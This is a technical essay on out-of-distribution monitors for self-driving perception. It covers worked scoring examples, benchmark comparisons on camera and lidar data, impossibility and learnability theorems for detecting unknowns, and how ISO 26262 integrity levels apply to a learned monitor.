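Suppose the detector in the town example sorts image patches into two classes, pedestrian and road, using only two features, z₁ and z₂. Pedestrian patches cluster around (−2, 0) and road patches around (2, 0). In both clusters the features vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1 for z₁ and 0.5 for z₂. The logits are −2z₁ for pedestrian and 2z₁ for road.

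The person in the dinosaur costume produces the features (3, 2). The squared Mahalanobis distance to the road cluster is

(3 − 2)² / 1² + (2 − 0)² / 0.5² = 1 + 16 = 17

The distance to the pedestrian cluster is 25 + 16 = 41, so the score is 17, the smaller of the two distances. If the clusters are bell-shaped, a threshold of 9.2 gives a false alarm rate of about 1%, because about that share of familiar patches lie more than 9.2 from their own centre. The costume's score is above this threshold, so the monitor raises an alarm.

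| Patch | Features | Probability of road | Energy | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical road | (2, 0) | 99.97% | −4.0 | 0 |
| Person in costume | (3, 2) | over 99.999% | −6.0 | 17 |
| Half-hidden pedestrian | (0, 0) | 50% | −0.7 | 4 |
| Grey mattress on the road | (2.2, 0.1) | 99.98% | −4.4 | 0.08 |

The detector classifies the costumed person as road with more confidence than it classifies a typical patch of road, so its confidence score does not flag the person. The energy score misses the person too. Both scores flag the half-hidden pedestrian, but the Mahalanobis distance does not. None of the three flags the mattress, because its features match those of the road.

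### From score to alarm

Developers can set the threshold using only familiar data held out from training. For a false alarm rate of 1%, they score 1,000 held-out frames and place the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. Estimating how closely this rate will hold on the road requires statistical analysis of the test data. This method does not measure what share of unfamiliar inputs the monitor detects.

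Some researchers also use unfamiliar examples to set the threshold. Keser and colleagues use a few familiar and a few unfamiliar samples. Delić and colleagues outline individual objects using the threshold that best balances missed and false detections on labelled anomalies. A threshold chosen this way may not suit other anomalies.

Published results often give FPR95, which has two opposite meanings. Keser and colleagues set the threshold at which the monitor accepts 95% of familiar images and report the share of unfamiliar images that it misses. Researchers who work on road anomalies and lidar usually set the threshold at which the monitor catches 95% of anomalies and report the false alarm rate. A manufacturer can set the first threshold before release, but setting the second requires a sample of the anomalies that the car will meet.

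Combining frames can make a weak score more useful. Suppose a monitor has a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5% per frame, and the car responds only if at least three of the last five frames score above the threshold. If the frames were independent, the detection rate would rise to 68% and the false alarm rate would fall to about 0.12%. But consecutive frames are far from independent. A shadow that looks unfamiliar in one frame will probably look unfamiliar in the next four, so the false alarm rate may hardly fall. At ten frames a second, the rule also delays the response by at least 0.2 seconds after the first high score, during which a car at 40 km/h travels about 2 metres.

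A slow change needs a different calculation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* distinguishes single unfamiliar inputs from a shift in the data as a whole, and requires detection of both. As a lens gradually gets dirty, no single frame may pass the threshold, though the average score over ten minutes is clearly higher than usual. One standard method keeps a running total C of how far the scores s exceed their familiar average m, less a small allowance d:

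C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + s_t − m − d)

The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a limit of its own.

The fallback has more options when the monitor locates the unfamiliar object. A monitor that scores whole frames indicates only that something in view is unfamiliar, so the car can slow down or hand over control. With scores for individual pixels or lidar points, the car may be able to steer around the object, and it can ignore an unfamiliar sculpture on the pavement.

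### Whole-frame monitoring of camera images

Keser and colleagues tested whole-frame monitors on unfamiliar objects and conditions. The familiar data came from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The unfamiliar images included real obstacles from the Lost and Found dataset, objects inserted by image-generation software, and synthetic fog and rain. The table shows their results converted to detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate.

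| Monitor | Real obstacles | Inserted objects | Dense fog | Synthetic rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 3% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 22% | 9% | 12% | 6% |
| GradNorm | 57% | 6% | 94% | 100% |
| CLIP features, Gaussian mixture | 64% | 34% | 53% | 57% |
| Grounding DINO features, normalizing flow | 84% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

The first three monitors use a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. GradNorm scores an input by how much it would change the network in training. CLIP and Grounding DINO are pretrained vision models. A Gaussian mixture is a density model made of several bell-shaped clusters. The energy score does worse than random alarms, which would reach 5%.

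The last row shows a large improvement, but it depends on pairing the right vision model with the right density model. With the same Grounding DINO features, a Gaussian mixture detects only 42% of the inserted objects. Keser and colleagues found the best pair by comparing results on the unfamiliar data, and a manufacturer cannot do that for conditions nobody has foreseen. Detection rates are also lower for subtler changes, with the best monitor detecting 64% of images with light fog and 65% of images with real rain but no drops on the lens.

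The obstacle test takes its familiar images from Cityscapes and its unfamiliar ones from another dataset, Lost and Found. Keser and colleagues chose Lost and Found because its conditions match those of Cityscapes, but a whole-frame score could still respond to differences in the streets or the camera. Testing the monitor on Lost and Found scenes with no obstacle would show how much of the 84% is due to the obstacles.

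### How rankings change between datasets

Road-anomaly monitors score each pixel, and researchers usually compare them by average precision (AP). Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and AP averages it over all detection rates. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) introduces a monitor of that name and lists published results for others. The table below gives the AP of five monitors in per cent. SMIYC is "Segment Me If You Can", a benchmark with one track for anomalies anywhere in the scene and another for small obstacles on the road.

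| Monitor | SMIYC anomalies | SMIYC obstacles | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | 88.70 | 93.30 | 79.70 | 46.04 |
| RbA | 90.90 | 91.80 | 85.42 | 70.81 |
| UNO | 96.33 | 93.20 | 88.50 | 74.80 |
| PixOOD | 68.88 | 88.90 | 96.39 | 93.55 |
| LARAD | 96.59 | 90.61 | 94.13 | 77.81 |

PixOOD is the worst of the five monitors on both SMIYC tracks and the best on the other two datasets. Mask2Anomaly is the best on small SMIYC obstacles but the worst on Lost and Found, which also consists of obstacles on the road. A manufacturer that chose a monitor by its results on a single test set could therefore get one that performs poorly on other kinds of anomaly. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's weakness on Lost and Found to its reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated objects.

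The published comparisons are also incomplete. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an AP of 75.01 on Lost and Found as the highest among all methods, but Mu and colleagues give a much higher figure for PixOOD. Comparisons that use the same network are more informative. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) keeps the Mask2Anomaly network, adds training that aligns image features with text, and raises the AP on Lost and Found from 46.0 to 69.5.

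### Results on lidar data

*Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains that earlier lidar tests used rare or excluded classes from ordinary driving datasets as stand-ins for unfamiliar objects. The newer benchmark Spotting the Unexpected (STU) contains real road hazards and objects that researchers placed on the road, such as chairs, buckets and surfboards. Older scoring methods do badly on its test set, where an ensemble reaches an average precision (AP) of 5.17% and the largest-logit score reaches 0.95%.

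Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raised the test AP to 61.31%. They create artificial anomalies by lifting irregular patches of road surface in recorded scans, and train the network to separate these from ordinary points. A second learned module adjusts the score to account for some classes being far more common than others. Removing this module lowers AP on the validation data from 74.24% to 58.69%. The choice of training anomalies has a much larger effect, as AP falls to 2.09% when the only ones used are the unlabelled objects already in the recordings, such as bins and parking meters.

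The test AUROC is 99.26%, but when Li, Xiang and colleagues grouped the flagged points into objects, they recovered only about 26% of the anomalous objects, compared with 51% on the validation data. The largest-logit score recovered about as many on the test set, but with far more false detections. The object figure is more relevant to safety than the AUROC because a car has to avoid whole objects.

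Anomalous points are so rare that even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. In *ReinSeg*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) combine lidar with eight cameras and test their monitor on 1,960 STU validation scans, in which about one point in 2,200 is anomalous. When the monitor detects 95% of the anomalous points, it also flags 10.61% of the normal ones, which is about 10,500 false alarms per scan, or nearly 250 for every anomalous point detected. Li, Xiang and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 1.43% on the validation data, which would mean about 1,400 false alarms per scan. Zhang and colleagues leave this result out of their comparison, in which their own average precision of 35.67% is the highest.

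Control experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that much of the improvement they attribute to camera images comes from elsewhere. Adding the images raises AP from 30.02% to 35.67%. When they replace the image data with learned values that are the same for every scene, AP is still 33.48%. Using images from another part of the same drive reduces it only to 34.96%. The monitor takes 45.9 milliseconds per scan on a powerful desktop graphics card, which is fast enough for ten scans a second if a car has similar hardware available.

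### The "wrong questions" argument

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better formulas cannot fix most of these scores, because the scores do not measure unfamiliarity. A confidence score measures how hard it is to choose between known classes, while a feature distance measures how unusual an input is in terms of the features the network learned to separate those classes. For example, training a network to tell cars from lorries does not require it to learn how either differs from a dog.

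Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and lorries, then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped with those for cats, and detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. With larger networks, they trained a further classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar features, although a real monitor could not have the unfamiliar ones in advance. Even this classifier could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs on the harder datasets. Limiting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful feature directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that helped with one dataset made detection worse on others.

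Across 14 image classifiers, confidence scores missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average at a false alarm rate of 5%. Familiar images that showed several objects also often produced high uncertainty, and the scores barely separated them from unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of around 0.6.

Li, Lu and colleagues also reject the usual remedies. With unlimited training data, the networks in an ensemble would agree even on unfamiliar inputs, so the disagreement score would fall to zero. Adding an "unfamiliar" class works only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that appear later. The team trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unfamiliar class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.

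A density model cannot by itself give the probability that x is unfamiliar, because that probability depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x) and the model supplies only the denominator. In one example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model scores values by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Treating larger values as less familiar gives 0.92. That rule corresponds to a very poor model of the familiar data, and it works only because the unfamiliar values in this example tend to be larger.

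The argument is convincing against monitors that rely on the perception component's own confidence or features, and Keser and colleagues' weak results with such scores are consistent with it. It is weaker against monitors with broadly pretrained features. Li, Lu and colleagues accept that broad training usually helps, but they find that even a very large vision model leaves an "irreducible" error of more than 5% on a hard dataset, which means an AUROC below 0.95 at best. However, they measured this limit with a linear classifier, and a more flexible one might separate some of the remaining cases. The limit also applies to only one set of features, and a monitor can use others.

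The lidar results fit the argument too. Lifted patches of road resemble chairs and buckets standing on a road, so training on these patches should help the monitor detect such objects, but it may not help with a cable hanging across the street. The results therefore support only a limited claim about the monitor, though it can still be useful. Proofs about which unfamiliar inputs a monitor can theoretically detect lead to a similar restriction.

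### Unfamiliar, wrong and hazardous

A monitor can aim to detect unfamiliar inputs, wrong outputs or only hazardous wrong outputs. Unfamiliarity is only loosely related to error. Keser and colleagues took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, ran them on images from India and used their best monitor to discard the least familiar images. They measured performance by the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over classes. For one network, discarding the least familiar three-quarters of the images raised the overlap only from 43.6% to 49.4%, so many errors remained in the images that looked most familiar. At a threshold that gives 5% false alarms on Cityscapes, the same monitor would flag essentially all the Indian images, including those the network handles well.

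This also makes the "wrong questions" argument matter less for a car, because confidence can be a useful sign of error even though it is a poor measure of unfamiliarity. For example, a half-hidden pedestrian in the training city is a familiar input, but an alarm is still useful if the detector's output leaves it unclear whether anyone is there.

Whether an error is hazardous depends on the object's position and the vehicle's path. Mu and colleagues give the example of a traffic cone, which is harmless at the roadside but dangerous in the lane. They argue that many monitors miss such cases because the object itself looks familiar. To train LARAD, they moved ordinary background objects onto the road in more than 6,000 Cityscapes images. LARAD can still only partly correct the problem, because one of its components is restricted to image regions where the segmentation network's confidence is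 below 90%, and so helps little where the network is confidently wrong.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses hazardous errors more directly by trying to detect when an object detector misses safety-critical objects. Developers can train such a monitor on a detector's recorded errors, but it may still fail in situations they haven't recorded. For example, it may learn that the detector misses people in dark coats, but not notice when the detector misses someone in a costume that nobody has filmed.

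The choice of target affects what a published detection rate is worth. Suppose that 60% of a car's hazardous perception errors occur on unfamiliar inputs, and that the monitor detects 84% of those inputs. On familiar inputs it raises an alarm 5% of the time, whether or not the output is wrong. It then raises an alarm on

0.6 × 84% + 0.4 × 5% ≈ 52%

of the hazardous errors. The monitor and fallback in the earlier town-driving example had to stop at least 90% of such errors. Even perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs would bring the figure only to 62%, so the other errors would need a different safety measure.

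## Why no monitor is guaranteed to beat chance on every unknown

For any practical OOD monitor, there are unfamiliar distributions on which it does no better than raising alarms at random. The proof applies to every score, however much data and computing power the developers have. But the result is limited, because the distributions in the proof need not contain anything dangerous or even new.

### The proposition and its condition

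*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) treats a monitor as a statistical test on one input at a time. Familiar inputs x follow a distribution P. The monitor computes a score φ(x), which can be any function of the input and may use exact knowledge of P. An alarm rule, such as a threshold, determines which scores raise an alarm. The paper's Proposition 1 can be put as follows.

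Let μ be the distribution of the score φ(x) when x is drawn from P, the distribution of familiar inputs. Suppose that, with positive probability under μ, the score does not determine which familiar input produced it. Then there are distributions Q, different from P, on which the detection rate equals the false alarm rate for every alarm rule that uses only the score.

The supposition is called a non-degeneracy condition, and it fails only if almost every score belongs to only one familiar input. Real monitors are far from this. A score stored in 32 bits has about 4.3 billion possible values, while the number of possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels has 24,083 digits, so huge numbers of images must share a score. A car also acts only on the alarm, which is itself a score with two values, on and off, and many familiar inputs share each value.

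### A proof with four street scenes

Suppose a camera can produce only four images, all equally common in the familiar data. The monitor's score depends only on whether the road is wet, with s₂ higher than s₁. The last column describes a car that drives only at noon.

| Input | Scene | Score | Familiar data | Noon only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Dry road at noon | s₁ | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| b | Dry road at dusk | s₁ | 1/4 | 0 |
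| c | Wet road at noon | s₂ | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| d | Wet road at dusk | s₂ | 1/4 | 0 |

In both distributions, half the inputs score s₁ and half score s₂. With a threshold between the two scores, the monitor raises an alarm on 50% of familiar inputs and 50% of noon-only inputs. With a lower threshold it always raises an alarm, and with a higher one it never does. The two rates are equal at every threshold, so the AUROC is 0.5.

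The general proof follows the same steps. It shifts probability among familiar inputs that share a score, making some less common and the rest more common, while keeping the total probability of that score unchanged. For example, halving the weight of the dusk scenes and rescaling gives each noon scene a probability of 1/3 and each dusk scene 1/6. This changes the distribution of the inputs but not of the scores, so no rule based on the scores can detect the change.

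A monitor can also do worse than chance. If the car drives only on dry roads, the monitor in the example detects nothing at a false alarm rate of 50%. At the same false alarm rate, a score based on time of day would always detect the car that drives only at noon, but would do no better than chance on the car that drives only on dry roads. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between out-distributions that applies to every score.

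Common remedies don't avoid the trade-off. Two monitors combined still produce one alarm, so the proposition applies to the combination. Some researchers flag inputs whose density under P is unusually high or low, but Zhang and colleagues show that this "typicality" test is no better than chance whenever the plain density score is no better than chance. Scoring a long sequence would help with the noon-only car, because the absence of dusk would eventually be noticeable. But a sequence is also an input, so the new score will fail to detect some other distributions of sequences.

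### Exact knowledge of the familiar data

The noon-only car encounters only scenes that are already in the familiar data. To exclude such cases, one might require an unknown to be something the familiar distribution cannot produce. The two distributions would then have disjoint supports, which means roughly that no input can come from both.

This requirement is not enough if the monitor still scores only wetness. If a costumed pedestrian on a dry road gets s₁, an overturned lorry on a wet road gets s₂, and the two are equally common, detection remains at chance. But developers who knew P exactly could use the probability p(x) as the score. This score would be 1/4 for each familiar scene and 0 for the pedestrian and the lorry, so an alarm whenever p(x) = 0 would detect every unfamiliar input with no false alarms. Zhang and colleagues show that this likelihood test is perfect whenever the supports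 are disjoint.

Developers can't be sure that the supports are disjoint. Zhang and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption for standard image collections, since no one would expect a collection of animals and vehicles to include a house number, but they call it untestable. The assumption is harder to defend for road data, because a fleet that recorded a town's streets forever would eventually film a carnival. Costumed pedestrians therefore arguably belong to the familiar distribution, with a very low probability.

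If the supports of the familiar and unknown distributions overlap, no test can be perfect, but one may come very close. If one familiar frame in ten million shows a costume, a monitor that flags every costume and nothing else has a detection rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 0.00001%.

Overlap also means that a more accurate model of the familiar data is not always better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues treated a trained image model as the true distribution of familiar data, briefly trained a second model on 40,000 images sampled from it, and used photographs of celebrities as unfamiliar inputs. The first model's exact density gave an AUROC of 0.96, and the less accurate second model gave 0.98.

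Even if the supports are disjoint, developers have to estimate p(x), and a small error can make the test fail. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones. A model that moves 0.01% of its probability evenly onto the unfamiliar images gives each of them a higher probability than any familiar image. Yet its average log-probability on familiar images, the usual measure of fit, falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8156.

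This could explain why density models sometimes rate unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a density model on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits, which gave an AUROC of 0.097, far below chance. When they also trained it to give digits a low probability, the AUROC rose to 1.000 and the fit to clothing hardly changed. The model could therefore separate digits from clothing, but only after training on the digits it was supposed to treat as unknown.

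### Learning from a finite number of recordings

Developers have recordings, not the exact distribution. Learning theory examines whether more recordings would eventually be enough. If unfamiliar inputs make up a share α of everything the monitor receives, its error is

(1 − α) × false alarm rate + α × (1 − detection rate)

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines detection as learnable if some training procedure, given only familiar data, is guaranteed to bring this error as close as desired to the lowest that the available decision rules allow. The guarantee must hold for every permitted pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions.

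If every pair of distributions is permitted, detection is not learnable with any useful set of decision rules. Fang and colleagues found that it generally remains unlearnable even when the two distributions have disjoint supports, meaning that they share no inputs, if the rules have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way, and it is usually finite for neural networks of a fixed size. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning in ordinary classification because the training data include examples of every class.

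Fang and colleagues also give positive results, including one for a finite number of possible inputs, which technically covers digital images. But they show that, measured by AUROC, learning fails once the number of possible inputs reaches (28d + 14) log(14d + 7), where d is the VC dimension of the comparisons between scores. Even the number of possible 100-by-100-pixel images far exceeds this limit for any network that fits in a car.

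Another positive result assumes that the familiar distribution is one of a finite list. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each distribution on the list, a single rule comes close to the lowest possible rate of both false alarms and missed detections, whatever permitted unknowns appear. Fang and colleagues consider the finite list realistic because developers have only a finite number of datasets. However, a dataset is only a sample, and a thousand hours of recordings do not determine which distribution produced them. A training procedure that starts with the complete list only has to find the right entry, which is close to knowing P exactly.

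Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result for disjoint supports. They showed that detection is still not learnable even when the decision rules are unrestricted and the number of samples can depend on the familiar distribution.

Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except perhaps for a tiny gap, and the only unfamiliar input is a number inside that gap. Any finite sample leaves spaces between its points, and the data cannot distinguish the real gap from these spaces. Suppose also that the trained monitor accepts a share v of the interval on average, giving it a false alarm rate of 1 − v. The monitor must then accept at least one number with probability v or more. If the unfamiliar input is that number, the detection rate is at most 1 − v, which is no better than chance.

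Garov and Chaudhuri prove that for any training procedure, there is some pair of familiar and unfamiliar input distributions, with disjoint supports, on which the trained monitor's expected error is at least α(1 − α), where α is the fraction of inputs that are unfamiliar. If α is 1%, this lower bound is 0.99%, slightly below the 1% error of a monitor that never raises an alarm.

### Assumptions that make detection learnable

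Garov and Chaudhuri then add further assumptions to that of disjoint supports. In some cases, developers can calculate in advance how many samples will be enough, whatever the familiar distribution is. In others, the procedure still reaches the desired error, but the number of samples it needs depends on the distribution, and developers can't calculate an upper limit in advance.

| Added assumption | Learnable? | Samples bounded in advance? |
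|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs are more than a known distance apart | Yes | Only if familiar inputs lie in a region of known size |
| One of the two distributions has a smooth density | Yes | Only if familiar inputs lie in a region of known size |
| The familiar support is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The familiar support is convex and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes | No, even in a region of known size |

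A density is smooth here if there is a known limit on how fast it can change between nearby inputs. A support is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Bounded support, meaning a region of known size, lets developers calculate in advance how many samples they need, but it does not by itself make detection learnable.

If no unfamiliar input lies within a known distance τ of a familiar one, a monitor can accept every input within τ of a training sample and raise an alarm on the rest. This monitor never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarm rate falls as developers add samples. It uses the nearest-neighbour score with a threshold set by the assumption instead of test data.

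Smoothness has a similar effect. If the unfamiliar density is smooth, it must be low near familiar inputs, so accepting small regions around the training samples causes few missed detections. If the familiar density is smooth, the monitor can accept only regions that contain enough samples.

If the support is convex, the monitor can accept everything inside the convex hull of the samples, the shape a rubber band stretched around them would form. This fails if, for example, 99% of familiar inputs lie exactly on a circle and 1% lie inside it. The hull of any finite number of samples then touches the circle only at the samples, so the false alarm rate is at least 99%. The method works when the familiar distribution has a density, because such a distribution cannot concentrate on the edge in this way.

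For a known distance τ and a region of diameter R, the calculation divides the region into M small cubes, where n is the number of dimensions:

M < (2√n × R / τ)ⁿ

The number of samples N that keeps the false alarm rate at or below ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, is

N = (M / ε) × ln(M / δ)

Suppose R is ten times τ, and ε and δ are both 1%. With two features, about 900,000 samples are enough, which a camera at ten frames a second would record in 25 hours if its frames were independent. With ten features, the formula gives about 5 × 10²¹ samples, or 15 trillion years of recording. Large vision models usually produce hundreds of features. The formula gives an upper limit on the number of samples needed, and data that fill only a small part of the space would need fewer. But developers could use the smaller number only if they knew that their data had this property.

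### Can a manufacturer check the assumptions?

Bounded support is the easiest assumption to check for camera images, because pixel values have a fixed range and developers can scale features to a fixed length.

Developers can disprove disjoint supports by finding a supposedly unfamiliar object in their own recordings, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the supports are disjoint. If camera noise could change any pixel by any amount, every scene could produce every image, and no two image distributions would have disjoint supports. When a monitor uses features computed by a network, the supports must also be disjoint in feature space. In the hand-worked example, a grey mattress and a road looked nothing alike to a person but had almost the same features.

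The assumption that unknowns lie at least some minimum distance from familiar images is implausible when distance is measured between pixel values. Suppose a distant pedestrian covers 250 pixels of a two-megapixel greyscale image and differs from the background by 100 brightness levels. Adding the pedestrian changes the image by a Euclidean distance of √250 × 100, or about 1,580. Making every pixel just two levels brighter changes it by √2,000,000 × 2, or about 2,830. A monitor that accepts all images within that larger distance, to tolerate ordinary changes in exposure, would also accept the image with the pedestrian.

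Broadly trained features may separate such images better, and testers can measure how far costumes or overturned lorries lie from familiar data. However, the smallest distance they measure is only an upper limit on the true minimum, because an untested kind of object could lie closer. τ has to hold for untested objects too.

Developers cannot check whether the unfamiliar density is smooth without samples from it. They do have samples of familiar data, but in hundreds of dimensions even millions of samples are too sparse to reveal sharp local changes in the familiar density. Developers could make the density smoother by adding random noise to the features, but this would also spread familiar and unfamiliar inputs towards each other and could make disjoint supports overlap.

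Convexity does not hold for pixels. Averaging a picture with a pedestrian on the left and one with a pedestrian on the right gives two transparent pedestrians, which no ordinary street scene contains. Features might be more convex, but many networks replace negative feature values with exactly zero. This puts familiar inputs on the edge of the feature space, as in the circle example, so the features may have no density either.

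A monitor based on a density model also needs an assumption about how the unknowns are distributed, because the model supplies only the denominator of the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x). *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) assumes that unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly over the space, which makes the numerator constant and a test based on exact density optimal. But the assumption depends on the choice of space. Images spread uniformly over all pixel values would almost all look like television static, unlike the images a car's camera records on the road. Inputs spread uniformly over a set of features would give a different mixture of images, and developers have no sample of unknowns to show which features, if any, make the assumption true.

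Assumptions about familiar data are easier to check, but they guarantee less. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, assume that each class's features follow a bell-shaped distribution, with the same spread for every class and equally common classes. They then derive a score that ranks inputs exactly as the true feature density would:

log Σ exp(−½ × squared Mahalanobis distance to class c)

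The sum runs over all classes c. Developers can compare the assumed distribution with their own features. But the guarantee is only that the score matches a density test, not that unfamiliar inputs have low density.

In Morteza and Li's experiments, the guarantee brought little advantage. With a 100-class image collection as the familiar data and a false alarm rate of 5%, their score missed 57.03% of unfamiliar images, while the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which has no such guarantee, missed 57.01%. With a 10-class collection, their score missed 37.21%, more than the 33.01% missed by the energy score, which is not always optimal under their theory.

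### Three meanings of "cannot be shown to beat chance"

If a supplier tells an assessor that its monitor "cannot be shown to beat chance", it may mean that no guarantee covers every unknown. That is true of all practical monitors, so it is no reason to prefer one over another, and testing cannot change it. In that case, the assessor needs to know which unknowns the manufacturer relies on the monitor to detect.

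The supplier may instead mean that detection is not learnable under the assumptions it accepts. Stronger assumptions could make it learnable, but the manufacturer would have to defend them in the safety case. Learnability requires the error to approach the lowest possible value even for the worst pair of distributions the assumptions allow. A monitor can fail to meet this requirement and still detect most of the unfamiliar objects it encounters.

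Finally, the supplier may have too little data on one named kind of unknown. Suppose the monitor has a false alarm rate of 5% and raised an alarm in two of ten independent encounters with overturned lorries. Random alarms at the same rate would flag at least two of the ten about 9% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor beats chance. A statistical test on more encounters could settle whether it does. This is the only sense in which the statement describes what testers know about this particular monitor.

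Confusing these meanings can lead people to dismiss valid evidence or apply it too broadly. If a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate raised an alarm in 900 of 1,000 independent encounters with costumed pedestrians, an assessor would be wrong to dismiss the result because of Proposition 1. The manufacturer would be equally wrong to present it as evidence about overturned lorries.

### What the proposition leaves open about roads

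Proposition 1 proves that undetectable distributions exist. It does not establish whether any of them occur on roads, how common they are or whether they are dangerous. The distributions in the proof contain only familiar inputs in different proportions. The perception component gives the same output for a dry road at noon whether the car drives all day or only at noon.

A change in proportions can still increase risk. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians at noon and 2% at dusk. If the car encounters equal numbers of pedestrians at each time, the detector misses 1.05% overall. If the car moves to a service that runs only at dusk, the detector misses 2%, nearly twice the earlier rate, and the wetness monitor raises no more alarms than before. The manufacturer can deal with this without relying on an OOD monitor by measuring the detector's performance separately at dusk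 and recording when its cars drive.

Proposition 1 does not predict how well a monitor will detect real unknowns, so this has to be tested, and the results vary. In Keser and colleagues' comparison, the best monitor detected most images with real obstacles, while the energy score did worse than chance. Li, Lu and colleagues identify common settings in which monitors based on a network's uncertainty or features are ineffective.

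Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the theory is so pessimistic partly because it covers the worst case, as if an opponent could choose the distributions after seeing the training procedure. Benchmarks have no such opponent, and their data may have helpful properties, such as a clear separation between familiar and unfamiliar images. They propose studying average performance instead, but have not yet proved that this would give better results.

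Roads have no such opponent either, apart from deliberate attackers, whom the cybersecurity standard covers. But the unknowns that remain at release are not a random sample. Developers have already fixed many of the failures that their tests and monitors revealed, so the remaining ones are more likely to be kinds that these methods miss. A monitor that helped find failures during development may therefore detect a smaller share of those that remain after release. An average over benchmark objects does not measure this effect, and Proposition 1 does not indicate its size.

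## What safety role the standards allow a learned monitor

A monitor that performs better than chance on only some unknowns can still be part of a safety case, depending on what the manufacturer claims for it. ISO 26262 includes several established claims for components that check other components. Engineers developed these claims for broken hardware and design errors, and most only partly fit a learned monitor.

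### How a monitor gets an integrity level

An automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) determines how rigorously a manufacturer must develop and check a function. The levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. QM ("quality management") ranks below A and requires only ordinary quality procedures.

Analysts rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening, survival uncertain), exposure from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability), and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). If no rating is zero, using the table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. The ratings below are invented for the town-driving example.

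| Event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car does not brake for a pedestrian | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Same failure with an attentive driver | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |
| Driverless car brakes hard for no reason with a van close behind | S2 | E4 | C3 | C |
| Driverless car does not brake for a pedestrian in costume | S3 | E1 | C3 | A |

The last row gets a low level only because it describes the situation so narrowly. A malfunction that stops the car from braking endangers every pedestrian, so analysts should use the first row.

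The analysts then set a safety goal for the event, such as "brake for pedestrians in the vehicle's path", and assign the level to that goal. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) explains that the requirements developers derive from the goal inherit this level. The hardware and software that carry out the function inherit it too. According to Automotive SPIN's *Experience with ASIL Decomposition* (2011), an element that serves several functions takes the highest level among them.

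A monitor's level therefore depends on how its output is used. If it only marks recordings for engineers to examine later, QM is enough. If the pedestrian goal depends on its alarm, the monitor inherits level D. If the alarm can also make the car brake, the monitor also inherits a requirement not to brake without cause, which is level C in this example.

Level D indicates how rigorously developers built the monitor, not how many unfamiliar inputs it detects. Salay and Czarnecki say the software part of ISO 26262 relies on rigorous development to make the error rate acceptable and does not focus on measuring that rate. They examined the roughly 80 methods it recommends, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, only about half of the verification and testing methods still apply. With a specification but a network that people cannot interpret, 97% of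 the testing methods apply, but only 26% of the verification methods do.

A learned monitor usually has both problems. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that ISO 26262 implicitly assumes a complete specification, while the only full description of a perception task may be its training set. Unlike a pedestrian detector's training set, which contains pedestrians, an OOD monitor's training set may contain no examples of what the monitor has to detect.

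### Safety mechanism

A safety mechanism detects a fault or controls its effects so that the vehicle stays in a safe state or reaches one. A learned monitor can do this for some faults. For example, if a failing image sensor covers the picture with coloured stripes, the monitor detects unfamiliar frames and its alarm can stop the car. If a pedestrian in costume triggers the same alarm, nothing has failed, so the alarm counts as a measure under ISO 21448.

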